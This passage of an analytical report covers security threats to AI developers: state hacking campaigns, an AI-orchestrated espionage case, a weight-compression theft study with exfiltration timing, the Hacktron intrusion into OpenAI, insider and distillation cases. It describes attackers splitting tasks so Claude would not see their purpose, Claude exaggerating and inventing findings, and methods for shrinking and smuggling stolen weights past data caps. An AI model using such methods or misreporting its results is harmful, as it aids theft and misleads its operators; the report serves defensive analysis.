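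The operation did not become public until December 2020, at least 15 months after it began. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered it after staff asked why an employee's account had registered a second phone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said his company's analysts thought more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, which would match the headcount of an OC5 operation. But Microsoft was also a victim, so it had some reason to describe the attacker as overwhelming.

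The SVR used much simpler methods against Microsoft's email. In late November 2023 it tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into an old test account without multi-factor authentication. From there it reached accounts with wider permissions and read the emails of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, but the operation continued. In March Microsoft said the SVR had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems.

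A competent individual could have guessed that password, but the SVR also knew what to do next and had the staff to continue after Microsoft discovered the intrusion. This fits the RAND scores, which are high for the simplest methods whether the attacker is a state or an amateur. A crude break-in is therefore poor evidence that the attacker was an amateur.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone and internet companies, lasted longer and spread more widely. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries dated the activity to at least 2021 and linked it to Chinese companies that supply the country's military and intelligence services. The public learned of it only in the autumn of 2024. By the end of that year the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among the victims, and the FBI later said it had affected at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. The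 intruders collected call records on a large scale, listened to some calls and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

The Salt Typhoon hackers got in mostly through known flaws in network equipment that the owners had not fixed, and the agencies had seen no use of zero-days. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said that her agency had found the same intruders on federal networks before anyone connected them to the telecoms breaches. Telecommunications was already designated a critical sector in the United States. Before Salt Typhoon became public, Nevo and colleagues had concluded from a 2023 American intelligence assessment that the protection given to such sectors does not reliably keep foreign states out. Designating an AI company as critical infrastructure would therefore not be enough by itself to protect it.

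A poorer state can get its own people hired at foreign companies, as North Korea does with IT workers. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, and helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running in their homes. One helper in Arizona, Christina Chapman, took part in a scheme that placed workers at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million between October 2020 and October 2023. United Nations experts have estimated that such workers earn the regime $250 million to $600 million a year. KnowBe4, a security-training firm, discovered one of these workers in July 2024 when a new employee's laptop began to load malicious software almost as soon as it arrived.

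Nevo and colleagues' experts gave placing a candidate a score of 3 out of 5 for a routine state operation. For companies that hire remotely, that score now looks low for the first step of getting hired, since North Korea has managed it hundreds of times and made a profit. But most of these workers wanted wages, and a remote contractor may have little access to a company's most sensitive systems. The cases show that a state can cheaply get someone onto the payroll, but they are much weaker evidence that this person could reach a model's weights.

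The four operations support the experts' main point that states succeed against large, well-funded companies, often by ordinary means. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators only know about operations that someone discovered, and may have missed the best ones. Companies also rarely publish failed attempts, so nobody can work out a success rate to compare with RAND's scores.

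Expert judgement has the same limit, in that specialists can't say how likely a given state is to attack a given AI company this year. They can say which methods exist, which ones a company should worry about first and roughly what each requires, and they can draw on experience that the public record lacks. Even when they agree, their judgement rests on the cases they have seen. That is a reason to trust them more on stolen passwords than on a billion-dollar operation, which hardly any of them can have watched from start to finish.

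### How AI changes the sum

RAND counts people and their time in its classes, but AI can now do much of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state using AI this way. It describes the September 2025 campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies in several countries.

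The attackers built a system that broke each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, Anthropic's model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to break in and which data to take. Most of the tools were open-source programs that any security tester can download.

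In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator needed two to ten minutes to review and approve the result. Someone who spent ten minutes on each four-hour run could in principle oversee 24 runs at once.

If AI does 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Anthropic estimated, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that tactical work was what limited the number of operations and leaves out the people who build the system, choose the targets and use the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

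Outside specialists raised several objections, the most serious of which concerns the evidence. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders can't easily check the attribution to China or search their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a similar complaint, along with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's charge that Anthropic was scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. That charge concerns Anthropic's motives, not whether the attack happened.

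TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other critics thought Anthropic had played down the human role. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found specialists split on how autonomous the operation was. Much of this dispute is about wording, because one can accept Anthropic's account of who did what and still think "autonomous" is too strong. Anthropic described an attack without substantial human intervention, but by its own account people approved every important step.

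According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, the critics also argued that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut Anthropic's claims. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI makes break-ins easy, but a weaker reply to the worry about the number of attacks, since an attacker who can easily make many attempts can tolerate many failures. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and if that means four or five, about one target in seven was breached.

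The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that the specialists who took part in its work on AI and cyber risk broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state-affiliated groups were still relying on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and known flaws, because these continued to work.

By September, Anthropic had a comparable case, an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. It appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop describes the campaign as Russian-aligned, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes it as suspected to be linked to Russia. Neither description means that the Russian government ran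 it. Anthropic said that in the operations it saw, people often supervised the work rather than doing it themselves. Its evidence again comes from the use of its own models, so it can't show how common this is among attackers generally.

According to CyberScoop's summary of the same Anthropic report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. One of the other disrupted operations was a workshop in which Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. If this summary is right, a small group may now have the technical ability that RAND assigned to OC3 or even OC4.

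An AI model can't give a criminal gang a state's other resources, such as legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or an agent inside the company. Most of the methods that RAND's experts reserved for states depend on resources like these. AI therefore narrows the gap between gangs and states in hacking, but much of the gap in other resources remains. States can also use the same models, and they have more people to direct the models and more uses for what they steal.

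In 2024, Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly: all five of the AI-specific ones, password cracking and social engineering (tricking people into helping). They did not mark the discovery of zero-days, but two years later Mythos was finding vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. Individual zero-days have sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and a 2017 RAND study found that on average almost seven years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of one and its public disclosure. A model that finds many zero-days would give a small group something close to the stockpile that only states were thought to have.

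Defenders can use such models to find and fix the flaws first. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' work expected AI to strengthen defence in this way, and also to make impersonation and deception more effective. If they are right, attackers will rely less on software flaws and more on deceiving employees, which was already the main worry of the specialists who studied how to protect algorithmic insights.

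## What controlled tests show about stealing a model or breaking into a lab

RAND's experts had to estimate how likely an attack was to work, but researchers can test some parts of an attack. Two tests from 2026 are directly relevant to AI companies. The first measured how far an attacker could shrink a stolen model, assuming they had already reached the server holding the weights. In the second, researchers broke into OpenAI, stopped once they had reached the company's internal code, and reported the break-in the same day.

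### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are so large that a company can slow a theft by limiting how much data can leave its servers each day. Stealing a 2-terabyte model under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day takes 200 days, or 20 if the thief first makes the copy ten times smaller.

The delay only helps if someone is likely to notice the theft. Suppose the company has a 1% chance each day of spotting the intruder. A theft that takes 200 days has a 13% chance of finishing undetected (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times), and one that takes 20 days has an 82% chance. If the daily chance of detection is only 0.1%, the 200-day theft also has an 82% chance.

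A cap also has to be high enough to let through the text that customers receive. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would serve roughly 330,000 people who each received ten pages a day. A service with 100 million such users would send out 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole model. It would have to cap each server or group of servers separately, and an attacker who controlled ten of them could take ten times as much as an attacker who controlled one.

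Caps do much less to protect algorithmic insights. A gigabyte of code and documents would take less than two and a half hours to leave under the same 10-gigabyte cap. A cap also doesn't stop an insider who carries the weights out on a drive.

### How small a stolen copy can be

Developers already compress models, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much more a thief could compress a model as a result. The method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only has to record the list and the matches. The thief then rebuilds approximate weights and trains them further to recover what the model has lost.

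The experiment used two open-weight Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits kept per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
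| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The compressed copy lost only 1.6 points when it was 14 times smaller than the original (the paper rounds this up to 16). Repairing it took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion used to train the original. The same repair applied to random numbers produced a model that could only guess, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy, not the extra training.

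However, the MMLU scores understate the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, and the 14-times-smaller copy assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original.

The 7-billion-weight model did much worse, losing 22 points when shrunk to an eleventh of its size. This may be because it had only a twentieth as much repair training, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the model's size.

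Brown and colleagues write in their summary that attackers could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The evidence for the upper end of that range is weaker. For Llama-3-70B, a model ten times larger than the bigger Qwen, they found that the rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, which would shrink a 140-gigabyte file to less than 1 gigabyte. But they lacked the resources to test whether the rebuilt model could still do anything useful. The tenfold reduction in the 20-day example is therefore plausible, but it is still a prediction that a large model would work after a hundredfold reduction.

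### What compression does to the length of a theft

Brown and colleagues put their results into a simple model of a theft from a public AI service. The attacker controls many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The time needed is:

days = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the data that can hide stolen material. If p is the chance of detection each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^days.

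They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), compression to one thirty-second of that size, and at most 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users. They also assumed that at most a tenth of the data could hide anything. Their highest values give these times:

| What the average user receives | Full model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
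| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compressing the weights makes stealing them 32 times faster, but adding images and voice to a text service makes the theft about a thousand times faster. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send media to customers. This may therefore help a developer more than making the weights harder to compress.

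These times depend on the paper's assumptions. The one-tenth share comes from research on text, and the paper applies it to images, sound and video for simplicity. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, extracting the compressed copy through text alone would take 51 years. The paper also assumes more severe compression than any in the Qwen tests, where the smaller model had already lost 8 points at 28-fold compression. It keeps the chance of detection at 0.1% a day however much the attacker does, although compressing terabytes of weights on a company's own server might well attract attention.

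### Three defences against a compressed theft

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. In one, they trained a model so that its weights were 3 to 10% harder to compress, which might lengthen a 20-day theft to 21 or 22 days.

Another defence, which they credit to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. However, an attacker can mathematically convert the pieces back to a common form, and the researchers recovered a useful single layer this way with few resources. Relearning the whole model at once proved much harder. They concluded that the defence was not enough on its own.

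They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was running. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. But in their theft experiment, the thief compressed the smaller Qwen heavily and then repaired it with 1 billion tokens, over 800 times as many. They did not test whether the watermark would survive that treatment or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

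A watermark doesn't stop a theft, but it could help trace one by showing which copy leaked and when, though not who took it. The owner has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the mark. That might be possible if a company released the stolen model publicly, but an intelligence service would presumably keep its copy secret.

### The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI

All of this assumes the attacker is already on the right server. On 25 July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a startup that sells AI security tools, showed how someone might get part of the way there. They published their account in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

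The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse software. A flaw in a component that processes uploaded images gave them control of the forum. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including several employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's internal code. The researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change to that code as proof of access, avoided reading anything sensitive, and stopped.

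The security researchers who used Claude to hack OpenAI reached accounts and a code repository. Their description of the attack does not mention model weights, though headlines such as CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* could suggest that they reached the model itself. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". A hostile intruder who wanted algorithmic insights might therefore not have needed to go any further.

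OpenAI fixed its own flaw about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later. On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report flaws. It said the payment was for the flaw in its own systems and not for "the actions against Discourse", because the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw.

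The exclusion is understandable because another company hosted the forum. But a foreign intelligence service would have ignored the rules, and a researcher who followed them would not have found this route.

Claude did some of the hardest technical work. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not build an attack that worked reliably against the forum software's default version. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to get a working attack overnight. The commentator Trent objects that people chose the target and found the way through the login system (*Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, 2026). He adds that a fix for the image flaw already existed, but the forum was still running the old version because nobody had treated it as a security fix.

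Trent is right that the failures were ordinary, but that isn't very reassuring. Large companies have many neglected components, and a model that can turn one into a working attack overnight makes it much easier to look for them.

In RAND's terms, a criminal syndicate could easily supply three people for three days. The researchers' figure of "less than 72 hours" leaves out some preparation, because Hacktron had begun studying frontier AI companies a few months earlier. Hacktron gains from the publicity, but OpenAI's fix and payment confirm that the flaw on its side was real.

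The exercise provides little evidence about detection, because the researchers reported the problem within about five hours of taking over the forum and had told OpenAI before they entered the employee's account. It did not test whether OpenAI would have noticed an intruder who stayed quiet for months, as the SVR did at SolarWinds.

It also doesn't show how hard it would have been to get from the code repository to the weights, and neither does the compression study. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman writes that AI agents penetrated the company's research infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident, but those agents started from a test environment that OpenAI was running.

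OpenAI has since widened its testing. In November it raised its top bounty for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), about 26 times what Hacktron received. The same month OpenAI announced an internal security exercise with an outside firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It also brought in Hacktron to test its connections to other companies' services (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*).

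### Data centres and full-scale exercises

Neither the compression study nor the break-in tested a data centre's defences against someone who enters the building, tampers with a chip or reads the signals that hardware gives off. RAND's experts disagreed most about such methods, so good tests of them would be especially useful.

Specialists still consider the groundwork for such tests unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. Participants ranked standards for top-tier red-teaming (authorised attacks that imitate a real adversary) second for cost-effectiveness. These standards would cover both AI systems and the infrastructure around them. For importance, they ranked hardware that protects weights while a model is running fourth, methods for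 auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth.

Employees of Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI companies, helped write the paper, and the company could profit if the field took the paper's advice. The paper discloses this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations with it in mind. The ranking lists what specialists want built and does not measure how well any data centre would withstand an attack.

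Without common standards, an announcement that a company has passed a red-team test is hard to interpret. The testers may have had two weeks and a list of permitted targets, or six months and permission to attempt physical break-ins. Even a test with few restrictions would fall short of the routine state operations that RAND describes, at least because testers cannot legally blackmail an engineer or tap a telephone network.

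AI companies seldom publish their own exercises, partly because describing an unfixed weakness would help an attacker. Outside researchers mostly publish their successes, because a failed attempt gives them little to write about. The Hacktron case therefore can't show how often such attempts work.

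## Recorded cases against AI developers

Few hostile acts against AI developers are publicly known. Most involve employees, job applicants or customers, and few involve foreign hackers breaking into a network. American officials have alleged or hinted at a foreign government's involvement in several cases, but nobody has yet publicly shown that a government ordered any of them.

### The Google engineer

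Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number at over 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes files on Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not mention model weights.

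According to the first indictment, from March 2024, he got past Google's checks by pasting material from its files into the notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google noticed some further uploads in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup, and only then searched his older network activity, about 19 months after the first upload.

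The startup, Zhisuan, planned to train large AI models in China. Prosecutors pointed to documents about rebuilding and improving Google's computing platform for China's needs, and to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury he might have been a bad employee but that this was not a crime. The defence also argued that the files were not legally trade secrets. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the files for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

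In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven convictions for stealing trade secrets but threw out the seven for economic espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. Chhabria found insufficient evidence of that intent or knowledge.

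MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports the judge's reasons. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He had made most of the uploads months earlier. The jury's opposite conclusion is still understandable, since a government that buys a computing platform built on stolen designs surely gets some benefit from the theft.

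On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they don't strengthen the failed espionage case.

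Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This slightly eases concern about Chinese espionage but not about Google's security, because even such a disorganized thief copied files for a year before the company noticed.

### Two attempts on OpenAI's systems, and one on DeepSeek's

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing people with knowledge of the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual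 with no known ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it also had an interest in keeping the matter quiet, and it did not go to the FBI, which was the most obvious way to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and says it did so for other reasons.

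A case from 2024 looks much more like ordinary state espionage. That October, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it called a suspected China-based adversary, had sent emails to its employees. The senders posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file that would have given them control of the reader's computer. OpenAI investigated after an outside tip and found that its filters had stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. In May, the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign that used the same malicious software and targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

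Such a narrow list of targets suggests that the senders wanted something specific. It does not show who employed them, and "China-based" refers only to where OpenAI thought they were.

Chinese developers have reported attacks too. DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its service, and QAX, a Chinese security company, said that attempts to guess passwords had come from internet addresses in the United States. Attackers routinely rent or hijack machines in other countries, so an address is poor evidence of nationality, let alone government involvement, whether the accusation is against the United States or China.

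### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to.

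ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account of the complaint. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him in October coming in and checking behind the television. He then left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

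OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder can still pick up information that isn't in any of those files, such as what executives think of an unfinished model and when they plan to release it.

The criminal charge does not depend on a foreign link, and the complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings. But in the announcement of the arrest, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats".

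On 18 October, prosecutors argued that Alfozan should stay in jail because he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the royal wrote to him in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. The Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

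This is suggestive, but it falls well short of an allegation that Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings. A job offer does not show that anyone told him to bug a room, and Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. The help with bail and travel is mainly relevant to whether he would flee, which was the question before the court. The prosecutors left his motive open in the same filing. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes them as saying he might have wanted to enrich himself, aid a foreign government, "or both".

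Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond, Compton (2026) reported in *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

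Reports differ on how far the judge accepted the defence's argument. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. However, Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) attributes the statement about evidence to the defence's motion, which it quotes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), reports that the judge saw no imminent risk of flight, a much narrower finding. It adds that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to start in January 2027.

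### False applicants and pressure on staff

Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator, before its November 2026 stock-market listing, that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted the company and that it expected more of them (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The quoted sentence does not mention a country or whether Anthropic hired any of these people.

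Investors usually read the risk warnings in such filings with some scepticism, because companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of. A statement that something has already happened is more credible, because a company can get into serious trouble for inventing it. The applicants may have been North Koreans seeking a salary, like the remote workers whom hundreds of other American companies hired by mistake. They may also have been spies, or people with an ordinary reason to lie about who they were. The filing separately warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

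Constantin also mentions two companies that do not train frontier models. One is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking its staff. The defendant's nationality and the stalking charge do not establish a link to the Russian government, and the case is more relevant to the risk to employees than to theft.

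The other company is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* had reported by August that Taiwanese prosecutors were holding an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, though Constantin may mean a different case. Smuggled chips would help a country train or run its own models, but buying them illegally does not require breaking into a developer.

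### How a distillation campaign works

The accusations with the most evidence behind them concern distillation, and here the "intruder" is usually a paying customer.

The customer collects a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers. After discarding the bad ones, they train their own model (the student) to give the same answers. Suppose x is a question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

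loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. Each adjustment makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A student model learns more from a worked solution to a mathematics problem than from the answer alone, so distillers try to make the teacher model write out its reasoning. Many developers hide or summarise that reasoning to prevent this. Distillers can also have the teacher mark the student's attempts, then use the marks as rewards in training the student.

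DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1, reports a test of how well a model learns from another model's answers. DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error and another on answers from R1. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6%. The smaller models that learned from R1 needed only about 800,000 examples. So a company with a decent model can gain a lot from a fairly small number of good answers, though mostly in the subjects its questions cover.

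The answers are also cheap. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. Getting access is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and suspend accounts that appear to be used for distillation.

### The September 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how companies get round these restrictions. Buyers go through resellers known as "transfer stations", through cloud providers, or through services that offer many models at once and hide who is asking. If a provider blocks one route, the buyers' software switches to another. Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also test the answers in case the provider has started to feed them poor ones.

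The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024 the six companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that British and American testers examined in July. Alibaba allegedly improved its Qwen models' programming and customer-service skills this way. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software work and tried to trick the agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

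The advisory is detailed enough that the agencies probably had some evidence, but some of the details don't fit together. It says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original version, though they could have contributed to the updates that DeepSeek later issued under the same names. The list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a permissive licence, so training on its answers is hardly an attack.

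The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development and more than a supplement to it. Scale alone can't establish this. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But DeepSeek's own experiment shows that a few well-chosen answers can make a large difference. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could do.

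The advisory's complaint about DeepSeek's costs has a similar problem. The advisory calls the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. It was misleading as a total, but DeepSeek's technical report had said from the start that it covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. At ordinary prices, the distilled data would probably have added much less than either of those. Distillation would mainly have saved DeepSeek the cost of working out how to produce such good answers.

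### Earlier accusations and the replies

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and it repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026.

That same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, which gets most of the attention in this dispute. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from other firms. Outsiders don't have the records to check this, and the same is true of Anthropic's reports on hacking campaigns. The company also competes with those it accused, and has long argued for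 tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The Next Web reports that the White House later also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with American developers.

DeepSeek responded to an early version of the accusation in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper along with the exchange with reviewers. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI's models. It said that the underlying V3 model had been trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. This is quite plausible, because a great deal of such text was online by then. But it does not address the later claims about fraudulent accounts, which can only be created deliberately. The Chinese government routinely rejects American accusations of technology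 theft as groundless.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

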